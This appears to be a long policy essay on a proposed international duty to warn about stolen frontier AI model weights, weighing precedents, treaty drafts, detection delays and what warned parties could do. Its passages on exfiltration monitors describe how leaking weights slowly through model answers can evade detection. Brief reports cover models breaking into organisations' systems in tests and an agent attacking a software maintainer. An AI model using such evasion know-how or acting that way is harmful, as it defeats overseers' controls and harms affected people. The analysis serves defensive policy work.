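The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a duty to warn when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other, by signing the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War in Washington on 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. They also promised to warn each other if their early-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to announce in advance any test of a missile that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other. For urgent messages they would mainly use the direct line between Washington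 and Moscow.

Those warnings could be embarrassing, and a government that reported interference with its radar was revealing a weakness to the country most able to exploit it. The agreement had no inspections and no end date. However, it covered emergencies in which silence could get both countries destroyed within the hour. Also, neither side could pick up the other's stray missile and use it, whereas a state that hears of stolen weights can try to get them for itself.

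More recent warnings between rivals have concerned terrorism. A 2015 directive called "Duty to Warn" requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, when the agencies have credible and specific information about a coming attempt to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. The agencies may instead warn whoever is responsible for protecting the intended victims. They may stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger their personnel, sources or methods.

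The United States privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat inside the country before two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people at a memorial ceremony in Kerman on 3 January 2024. Islamic State claimed the attack. American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning had been early and specific enough to help Iran stop the attack or reduce the death toll. Little is publicly known about what Iran's security services did with the information.

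The warning to Russia is better documented. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately and, according to the *Washington Post*, named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue, as a possible target. On 19 March President Putin called the Western warnings provocative and compared them to blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said afterwards that the American information had been too general to identify the attackers. The *New York Times* reported that the Americans had held back details for fear of exposing their sources.

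That episode shows the drawback of answering the strategic objection with a short, cautious warning. The sender left out details because it didn't trust the recipient, and the recipient, which didn't trust the sender, could call what remained too vague or malicious. But such warnings sometimes work. In December 2017 Putin telephoned President Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped Russia prevent bombings in St Petersburg.

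Supporters of a duty can cite these cases as evidence that a government will warn a rival even during a period of great hostility, and can do so without revealing its methods. Opponents can reply that this needs no treaty, since only Washington's own directive required the warnings. They could propose extending that directive to stolen models, which it would now cover only if the agencies knew of a specific plan to hurt somebody. The analogy is weakest against the main strategic objection, because a state warned about a stolen frontier model might well want a copy, whereas neither Iran nor Russia wanted the attack on its own people to succeed.

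### Whether a promise means anything without inspectors

People who want inspections first worry instead that states will break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that some states may see an advantage in breaking an agreement about AI, so the others need a way to detect violations rather than rely on goodwill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that great powers' main reason to comply with an agreement that has no means of enforcement would be to avoid damaging their reputations. That reason supports a duty to warn only if other states eventually find out about the theft.

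Other states would find it unusually hard to learn that a theft had gone unreported. An inspector can discover that plutonium is missing from a factory by counting it, but a thief copies model weights, so the developer still has all of them. The evidence is in computer logs and the memories of a few security engineers. If a government and a company agreed to keep quiet, outsiders might not learn of the theft until the model did harm, and perhaps not even then.

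The most detailed proposal from this camp is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. The researchers assume the parties would not trust each other, so they make verification central to the agreement.

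States would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would do this by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use and secret intelligence. If a government seemed to be hiding a data centre, inspectors could make a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site that the government had not offered to show them. People who worked there could also report it. Each source makes up for gaps in the others. A satellite can detect a building that uses a suspicious amount of power, but not what the chips inside are computing. An engineer who works there may know what they are computing but, without whistleblower protection, have no safe way to tell a foreign official.

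*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI authors. It would have an executive council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approve challenge inspections by majority vote. Each member would have one vote, so neither China nor the United States could block an inspection alone. The November agreement would instead start with a council of only those two countries, which could later admit others.

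### What the MIRI draft would do about stolen weights

MIRI's overview of the November agreement covers chips, training, research and enforcement, but does not mention stolen weights. The annotated treaty requires a state that discovers a training run above the permitted size to stop it and report it to the new international agency. Running a stolen model without training it further does not trigger this duty to report.

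The controls on chips would still hinder a thief. Under both texts, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an NVIDIA AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, too little to hold an uncompressed model of several terabytes. However, compression can shrink a model to perhaps a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, and the limit applies to computing speed, not memory. The training limits also would not stop the thief from removing the model's safeguards, since that takes far fewer than 10^22 operations and runs below that threshold need no approval. The rules would therefore make it hard to use a stolen model on a large scale in any country that had joined, but somebody could probably still run one compressed copy in secret.

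States could use the same three sources of information to check compliance with a duty to warn. Whistleblowers would be the most useful, because the security engineers who trace a theft know whether their company reported it. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, with strong precedent. Intelligence services might come across the stolen copy and ask the developer's government why it had said nothing. A challenge inspection would be harder to use, because inspectors would have to read the developer's security logs. The company could have altered those logs, and a foreign inspector would learn a lot from them about how to steal from it. MIRI's researchers accept that inspection in general may leak sensitive information. The strategic objection to a duty to warn therefore grows stronger as inspections become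 more convincing.

MIRI's researchers also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before anyone could use them, although physical inspections could replace some of the missing technology. If states have to wait for both the political will and the verification methods before they warn each other about stolen models, they may wait a long time.

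### Starting with a modest duty

Supporters of a duty to warn therefore suggest that states start small, by naming contact points, exchanging a few warnings and seeing whether the other side acts on them. None of this requires letting foreigners into a data centre. The 1971 agreement is an encouraging precedent. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated it during their talks on limiting nuclear arms, and eight months after signing it the two governments signed their first limits on missiles and missile defences. Each checked the other's compliance from a distance, mainly by satellite. But inspectors did not visit missile sites until after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 16 years after the first agreement, and few people who worry about AI think they have that long.

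Nobody can show that the earlier agreement made the later ones possible. Finke thinks governments let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear sites because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If he is right, fear of the danger matters more than practice with small treaties. A duty to warn might still help, since a few real reports of stolen models would do more to convince a sceptical government of the danger than hypothetical cases would.

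MIRI's position on small steps is mixed. The November paper includes a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. The annotated treaty advises against beginning with measures that leave AI research running, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. This advice is about superintelligence and doesn't rule out a duty to warn about theft. But diplomats have limited time, and a government that has signed a treaty on warnings can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem.

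The more serious danger is false assurance. Suppose a treaty has been in force for five years and no warning has arrived. A health ministry could conclude that there have been no thefts and cancel the emergency software repairs it had planned, when a government had kept two thefts secret. States can hide much worse under a treaty without inspections. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such programmes.

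This objection is weaker against a duty to warn than against a ban. If half the parties to a ban on dangerous AI cheat, the rest may fall behind and be worse off than without a treaty. But hospitals and software companies would benefit from a duty to warn even if states reported only half of all thefts, because they would still get warnings they would otherwise have missed, and the honest states would lose comparatively little by sending them. The benefit disappears only if governments assume that no warning means no theft. They could avoid this by funding their own intelligence work and software repairs as though the treaty did not exist, though this will be harder after ten years with few warnings than in the year they sign.

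## Can a theft or credible threat be recognised in time?

The deadlines in the reporting laws and the illustrative treaty clause start only when somebody discovers a theft or has good reason to suspect one. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights and the developer notices 122 days later. A 72-hour deadline means the developer must tell its government by day 125. Shortening the deadline to 24 hours moves that to day 123, which is hardly better for a hospital that the thief could have attacked since the first day.

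### Who sees the signs

A developer can notice a theft in its own traffic and logs, but other signs reach other people first.

| Sign | Who usually sees it first | How a theft can go unnoticed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual outgoing traffic | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts its servers | The thief sends the data slowly or hides it in normal traffic |
| Access logs | The developer's security team | The thief uses a real employee's account, or nobody reads the logs |
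| A tip about an insider | A colleague or business contact | People assume an innocent explanation |
| Secret intelligence | A government, perhaps not the developer's own | The agency keeps quiet to protect its source |
| A copy, or its effects, elsewhere | A journalist, researcher, cloud company or victim | The thief keeps the copy private, or nobody recognises the model |

Before copying starts, there is no outgoing traffic to detect, so the evidence of a credible threat is usually a tip, an intercepted message or a failed attempt recorded in the logs.

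Weights take up terabytes, so a thief who copies them quickly creates a burst of outgoing data. In May 2025 Anthropic described new protections for model weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise some actions. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reports that the bandwidth limits help to detect theft as well as prevent it.

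A developer can't block all outgoing traffic, because its customers are paying for answers. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by rerunning the prompts on a trusted machine and comparing the results. Small numerical differences between machines also cause mismatches, so a single mismatch doesn't prove theft. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about one day without these checks, and more than 200 days for an intruder trying to avoid detection by them.

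The speed of a theft also determines what a warning can achieve. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, a very fast theft is over before anyone can stop it, so a warning can only help people respond to the stolen copy. If the theft takes days or weeks, the developer may be able to interrupt it. If it takes months or years, the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

The developer still has to decide when enough small mismatches have added up to justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence from one answer to the next. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, as long as normal traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to set it up. In tests on four models, it caught a simple version of the attack every time, after a median of 6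 to 14 answers. When the attacker knew more about the server and leaked the data more slowly, it sometimes raised no alarm in 250 answers. This kind of monitoring also cannot detect someone who copies the files directly with an administrator's account, as in the hypothetical case.

The victims of an intrusion can find it just as hard to notice. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests, beginning in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company made contact with two of the three, and neither had noticed. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion by OpenAI's models, but the developer's government can't count on the owner of a foreign server to find stolen weights on it.

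### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best figures on detection come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders in the cases it investigated during 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage (the figure in the example above) and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so resemble the insiders that AI developers worry about.

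The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the investigations. An outside organisation told them of the intrusion in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14 per cent.

Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders back into a network, lasted much longer, at an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of the entry is gone by the time they find such an intruder. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders install the program on network equipment with little storage of its own, which leaves investigators few traces. A developer might therefore know that somebody had been in its network for a year but not whether they took the weights.

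These figures are only indirect evidence about weight theft. They combine break-ins at many kinds of organisation and include only those that were eventually discovered. If the most skilful thieves are never caught, the true delays are longer. But a frontier developer probably watches its weights more closely than most companies watch their networks, which would make the delays shorter. The delays are also measured from the intruder's entry, and a thief might copy the weights on the first day or the last. A state that steals a model is unlikely to tell the victim. Attackers do that mainly to demand money, as in Mandiant's ransomware cases, where they were the first to tell the victim 44 per cent of the time. The figures make a delay of several months plausible, but nobody can calculate a typical delay for weight theft from them.

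### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

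*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online location using information from an earlier leak at another company. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access went any further.

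Accounts differ on how long this lasted. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin of 28 April, dates the limited release to 14 April, one week before the Bloomberg story. *The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached*, a blog post by the software company Infinum, puts the gap at two weeks. Anthropic had revoked the access by the time of the bulletin.

The outsiders could send prompts to the model but did not have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. But the case is a warning about detection. Anthropic was deliberately keeping the model from the public, yet outsiders used it for at least a week before journalists revealed the access. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that the company also learned of the access from the journalists, though it may already have had suspicions.

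David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that if a random online group could break in, China must already have done so. His conclusion about China is a guess, but it is reasonable to worry that a more capable intruder would not have given journalists a demonstration.

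### Linwei Ding's uploads

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how long an insider can go unnoticed. According to the March 2024 indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 500 by 2 May 2023. He first copied the contents into new documents, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During this time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own.

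On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to a different account, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the first set of uploads 587 days after they began. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding's one-way flight to Beijing.

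Google had most of the evidence in its own records but no particular reason to look at it until it heard about Beijing. If it had kept only 90 days of records, the search would have reached back only to the end of September 2023 and missed the whole first set. A duty to notify might therefore need to come with a duty to keep logs for much longer, because otherwise a company can avoid reporting a theft by not keeping the evidence.

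Ding took designs for the chips, computer systems and software that Google uses to train and run large models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not take the models' weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge had thrown out part of the verdict. The judge rejected the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned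 over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

More than four years after the first upload, prosecutors had still failed to prove that Ding knowingly helped a foreign government. A duty to notify might never apply if it depended on first establishing whom the thief was working for.

### Eight criteria for telling other countries

Once somebody has noticed an incident, they have to decide whether it is serious enough to tell other countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, offer a procedure for this decision. They started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an official would work through roughly in order:

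1. whether AI helped to cause the incident
2. whether the incident is in scope, since some states may exclude military uses
3. whether it meets a condition for immediate escalation
4. whether it belongs to a pattern of related incidents
5. what kind of harm it has done, and how severe
6. whether it could spread across borders
7. whether it could do irreversible harm that reaches other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness others may share

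The official can escalate the incident to set off an international response, send an alert that offers information or support, or take no international action.

The theft of weights meets the third criterion if the model, without its safeguards, would make serious misuse much easier. The criterion also covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that have escaped their developer's control. In these cases the official escalates before anyone has confirmed harm.

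Gomez and colleagues object to waiting for confirmed harm because the developer knows about the theft but can't see the harm, and victims who see the harm may not know about the theft. The same problem makes California's injury requirement hard to apply. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there may be only a short time to intervene. They also argue for compulsory reporting because developers have only a weak incentive to report.

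The researchers tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and on altered versions of each. Five warranted escalation: a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexual deepfakes with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two warranted an alert: an exposed database of login tokens, and an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. The researchers discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI, the military use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

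None of the ten was a confirmed theft of weights, so the rule on theft rests on the researchers' reasoning and has not been tested on one. The Russian operations are still relevant because intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the pattern, which no developer's own systems had shown. If a stolen model turned up abroad, the same sort of people might be the first to notice, and they would need to know whom to tell.

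The procedure would need some adjustment for theft. When a human intruder steals a model, AI is what was stolen and arguably not a cause, so an official who took the first criterion literally might dismiss the case before reaching the third. The phrase "significant uplift in misuse risk" is also hard to apply quickly. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes for vague legal terms before an incident happens, and their own phrase also needs one. For example, a state could list in advance the models that had scored above a set level on tests of hacking ability.

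The criteria exclude the intruder's intention, partly because officials can rarely determine it in time. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The criteria also exclude how long detection took, since that depends on the monitoring and not on the incident. This is reasonable, but it means the criteria help only after somebody has noticed the theft.

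### How likely a theft must be before a warning is worthwhile

A credible threat is by definition uncertain, so a duty that covers it needs some threshold. One way to set the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the theft is real, K the cost of a false alarm, and B the harm that a timely warning would avert if the theft were real. The expected benefit of warning is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × K. The benefit is larger when

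p > K / (B + K).

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 million in emergency work and disruption, and a timely warning averts $980 million of damage. A warning is then worth sending if the probability that it is right is above 20 / (980 + 20), or 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, an average of one warning in 50 would be right and save $980 million, and the 49 false alarms would cost $980 million in total.

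All three inputs are guesses. K is the easiest to estimate, since companies know roughly what an emergency repair costs. B depends on whether the thief uses the model, how much damage that does, and how much of it the recipients could prevent. Nobody has data on any of these, because no theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed. The threshold would rise to about 17 per cent if B were $98 million and fall to 0.2 per cent if B were $9.8 billion. If the recipients could do nothing useful, B would be zero and no warning would be worth sending.

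The probability is also a judgement, though a security team can make it more carefully. Suppose one in 10,000 alerts of a certain kind comes from a real theft. The team finds a sign that is 100 times as likely in a theft as in normal work, which raises the probability to about 1 per cent. A second, independent sign that is 20 times as likely in a theft would raise it to about 17 per cent. But signs are often not independent. If an administrator is moving files late at night from a hotel in another country, one business trip could explain both the hour and the location.

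Officials can't get a precise number from the formula, but they can use it to rule out some thresholds. Requiring a theft to be more likely than not would make sense only if a false alarm did at least as much harm as a warning could prevent. That seems unlikely for a model that could help someone shut down hospitals.

A very low threshold is also dangerous because, at 2 per cent, nearly all warnings could be false, and recipients would learn to ignore them. Each new warning would then cost more, because it would further damage the sender's credibility, and avert less harm, because fewer people would act on it. If repeated false alarms doubled K to $40 million and halved B to $490 million, the threshold would rise from 2 to about 7.5 per cent. A sender therefore has to include the effect on later warnings when estimating the cost of a warning.

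The harm from a false warning also depends on who receives it. A mistaken confidential call to one government office disturbs few people. If such a mistake costs $100,000 and a correct call averts $100 million in losses, the call is worth making when the chance that it is correct exceeds about 0.1 per cent. A public alert that sends thousands of hospitals into emergency repairs should need much better evidence.

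Nobody will want to do this calculation during an emergency, so a government could do it in advance and turn the result into a short list of facts that require a call, such as an unexplained transfer from a machine that holds weights, or an intelligence report that names the developer as a target. Google knew on 8 December 2023 that Ding had moved confidential files to a personal account. If those files had been the weights of a dangerous model, the transfer alone should have required a call, regardless of anything he had signed.

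### A first notice, or a confirmed one

The formula above compares warning now with never warning, but a developer can also wait and investigate. Suppose an investigation would establish within two weeks whether the weights were stolen, and a warning sent then would avert half as much harm as one sent today. Waiting avoids the $20 million cost of a false alarm if there was no theft, but gives up $490 million of the benefit if there was. With these numbers, the developer should wait if the probability of theft is below about 4 per cent and otherwise warn at once. Waiting is therefore sensible when the suspicion is weak and the investigation is quick, but less so when the investigation could take months, as it may if the logs are incomplete.

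Staged reporting avoids much of this dilemma. The developer sends a brief first notice to a few people, then updates it as the facts emerge. Infinum, which sells security advice, argues in its post on Mythos that the main cybersecurity standards call for this, because people can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard about. But it acknowledges that a false alarm about such a notorious model would do harm. Anthropic had not publicly said whether it warned the approved companies directly. Infinum points out that each of them would have needed to check its own systems.

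The main disadvantage of an early notice is that it may be wrong, and a correction doesn't always reach everyone who saw the original. It may also be too vague to act on. A hospital can't do much with the news that somebody may have stolen a model, so the first notice should usually go to the developer's own government and to the companies that host the suspect servers. A company might also meet its deadline with an empty first notice and then take months to send the rest. A rule could prevent this by requiring each notice to state how confident the sender is and when the next update is due.

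In the hypothetical case, the developer could tell its government on Monday morning that somebody had used an administrator's account to copy the model's weights, that it did not know who, and that it would report again by Tuesday noon. If the developer then learned that the administrator had been making an approved backup to the two foreign servers, it would withdraw the first notice in the second, and only a few officials would have lost a day's work.

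## What could a warned party do, and what help could be given?

A warning is worth sending only if somebody can act on it, and some people doubt that anyone can after model weights are stolen. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three AI emergencies, including a foreign state's theft of a powerful model. It concludes that the government "has few options" once the weights are out and should put most of its effort into prevention. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records similar doubts from a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. It notes that finding an incident earlier helps only if somebody can then intervene, which may be impossible for the worst incidents, however early they are found.

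The difficulty of recovering stolen weights is a good argument for spending more on security, but a weaker one against warnings, because people can limit the harm without recovering them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. A warned hospital, for example, can fix the holes in its software before someone exploits them.

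### How much time a warning buys

Suppose the thief can first attack on day A after the theft, a warning arrives on day W, and the recipient then needs R days to protect itself. The recipient is exposed for W + R − A days, or not at all if that number is zero or less.

Suppose the thief needs 20 days to get the model running and find usable flaws. A software company needs 14 days to write a repair, and hospitals need another 30 to install it, so R is 44. If the warning arrives on day 1, the hospitals are exposed for 25 days. If it arrives on day 31, they are exposed for 55. The early warning more than halves the time in which the thief can attack them.

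A shorter exposure helps more against a thief working through a long list of victims than against one targeting a particular hospital, who may need only one of those 25 days.

### What each recipient could do

The table compares five measures. The two-week time for a software repair is an average from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the other times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time needed | Thief against whom it fails |
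|---|---|---|
| Software makers repair flaws | Two weeks for a serious flaw, then weeks or months until customers install the repair | One who attacks in the first days or needs only one flaw |
| DNA-synthesis firms tighten screening | Days to check orders by hand, months to improve the software | One with a synthesis machine, or with a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Cloud companies look for the model or refuse to run it | Hours to find an exact copy, weeks to review customers | One with enough chips of their own |
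| Hosting sites remove copies | Hours to days | One who keeps the copy private |
| Police seize servers | Hours to days at home, often months abroad | A state on its own territory, or anyone with a second copy |

Software makers have an unusual advantage, because the AI developer still has the stolen model and can use it to search the same programs the thief might search. It should find many of the same flaws, though not exactly the same set, since a model can give different results when it searches the same code twice. Using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. But people have to check what the model finds and make the repairs, and Anthropic says that some open-source maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly. A warning that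 came with thousands of unsorted flaws might delay the most important repairs.

DNA-synthesis firms need a warning only if the stolen model is good at biology. They make DNA to order and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Wasil and colleagues imagine a model that designs pathogens different enough from the known ones to pass screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and several screening companies tested a version of this problem by using AI tools to redesign toxins. Screening software missed many of the redesigned toxins at first, but after updates it caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. Until such updates are ready, a warned firm could have staff check orders from new customers by hand.

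A cloud company can search its storage for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. This is quick, but it fails if the thief has changed even one weight, because that changes the fingerprint. The company could instead look at who has recently rented enough chips to run the model. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which narrows the search but still leaves many innocent customers. Checking what those customers are running would raise serious privacy problems. No public case shows a cloud company finding a stolen frontier model by either method.

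Removing files from hosting sites has a poor record. After Meta's language model leaked in 2023, Meta asked sites to take copies down, but people kept distributing it over a file-sharing network that no single company controlled. Removal still has some value if most of the danger comes from amateurs.

Police can disrupt ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' computers and demand money, by seizing their servers, but the gangs can recover quickly. In February 2024, police forces from several countries seized 34 servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest such gangs. LockBit was back online within a week, though the operation had damaged its reputation among the criminals it worked with. A thief with stolen weights could recover even faster by keeping a spare copy elsewhere.

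### Criminals, insiders and states

A warning helps most against a criminal gang. Gangs want money, attack many victims and usually rent their computers, so nearly every measure in the table hinders them. Repairs leave them fewer potential victims, and checks by cloud companies make it riskier for them to run the model.

An insider may have the only stolen copy for days or weeks while looking for a buyer or a new employer. Calling the police quickly then helps far more than warning many people. The FBI searched Linwei Ding's property the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and a day's delay could have put him beyond the FBI's reach. Telling hundreds of hospitals about the theft at this stage would protect them very little and might push the insider into a quick sale.

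A well-equipped state has its own chips, has no reason to publish the model and can ignore a foreign search warrant. Repairing flaws still hinders its hackers, but the state can choose a few valuable targets and attack them before the repairs arrive. Wasil and colleagues worry about a worse outcome, which a hospital could do nothing about, in which the state uses the stolen model to build stronger ones and loses control of them. Nearly all of Wasil and colleagues' suggestions are for the period before the theft, such as locking down the data centre, disrupting the attacker's hacking operations, or talking to its government. Against a state, a warning of a credible threat to the developer is probably worth more than any number of warnings after the theft.

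A warning that names the stolen model and its best skills would help software makers decide which repairs to do first. They should be repairing their software anyway, because other developers may soon have similar models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a thief who stole such a model would have had an advantage only for that long. But software makers can't do every repair at once, and the thief can do the most harm during those months.

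### What help a victim could ask for

Most recipients of a warning would not know how to defend themselves against an unfamiliar model, and might ask the developer or its government for four kinds of help.

Forensic help means finding out where the copy went and what the thief did with it. The developer can give foreign police the file sizes, digital fingerprints and network addresses to look for. Its engineers who know how the model is normally stored and run can also help, in person or by video.

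The developer can also share its test results, which show what the model can do without its safeguards. If a government learns that the model is excellent at breaking into Windows networks but poor at biology, it does not need to involve DNA synthesis firms. But detailed results could help another thief decide whether the model is worth stealing, so the developer would probably share its conclusions and keep the test material private.

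Preserving evidence is the most urgent kind of help and one of the least demanding. Hosting companies routinely delete connection records, and switching a server off erases its working memory, which may contain the password to an encrypted disk. Formal requests for evidence often take months, but a party to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares the request.

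The fourth kind is defensive access, which lets defenders use the stolen model, or one at least as good, to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that leading developers should usually have better models than those that have spread, because they keep training larger ones. Whether that is enough depends on how far ahead they are and whether the capability in question favours attackers or defenders. In software, a defender can repair a flaw permanently, but an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw.

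### Project Glasswing as an example of defensive access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. This is the largest test of defensive access so far, though no theft prompted it. Launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence*). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care.

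The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had repaired 75. For flaws of every severity, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes a count of 97 repaired out of 1,596. The counts were low partly because projects normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it was missing some repairs. But it also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

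The projects had not caught up by the end of the summer. Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. After nearly five months, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, which he could not reconcile with the ledger's 202. Most of the more than 26,000 findings had not reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first.

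The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Companies also repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. After a theft, a developer might therefore help open-source projects more by lending engineers than by lending a better model for finding flaws.

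Glasswing also reached very few of the organisations that needed it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and by June about 200 organisations had them. Anthropic chose partners that met its security requirements and whose failure could typically affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect widely used software, but a hospital in a small country would benefit only indirectly, when its suppliers released fixes. A duty to assist would at least entitle that country's government to ask for access and get an answer.

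Each new user also gives outsiders another way to reach the model, as Anthropic found when a group gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Export rules can also block defensive access. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country that promised defensive access by treaty would need to make sure its own export rules allowed it.

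### The Assistance Convention as a model

The Assistance Convention, the companion treaty to the Early Notification Convention, has the most fully developed rules on helping another country in a technical emergency. It took effect in February 1987, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* reports 131 parties, including four international organisations.

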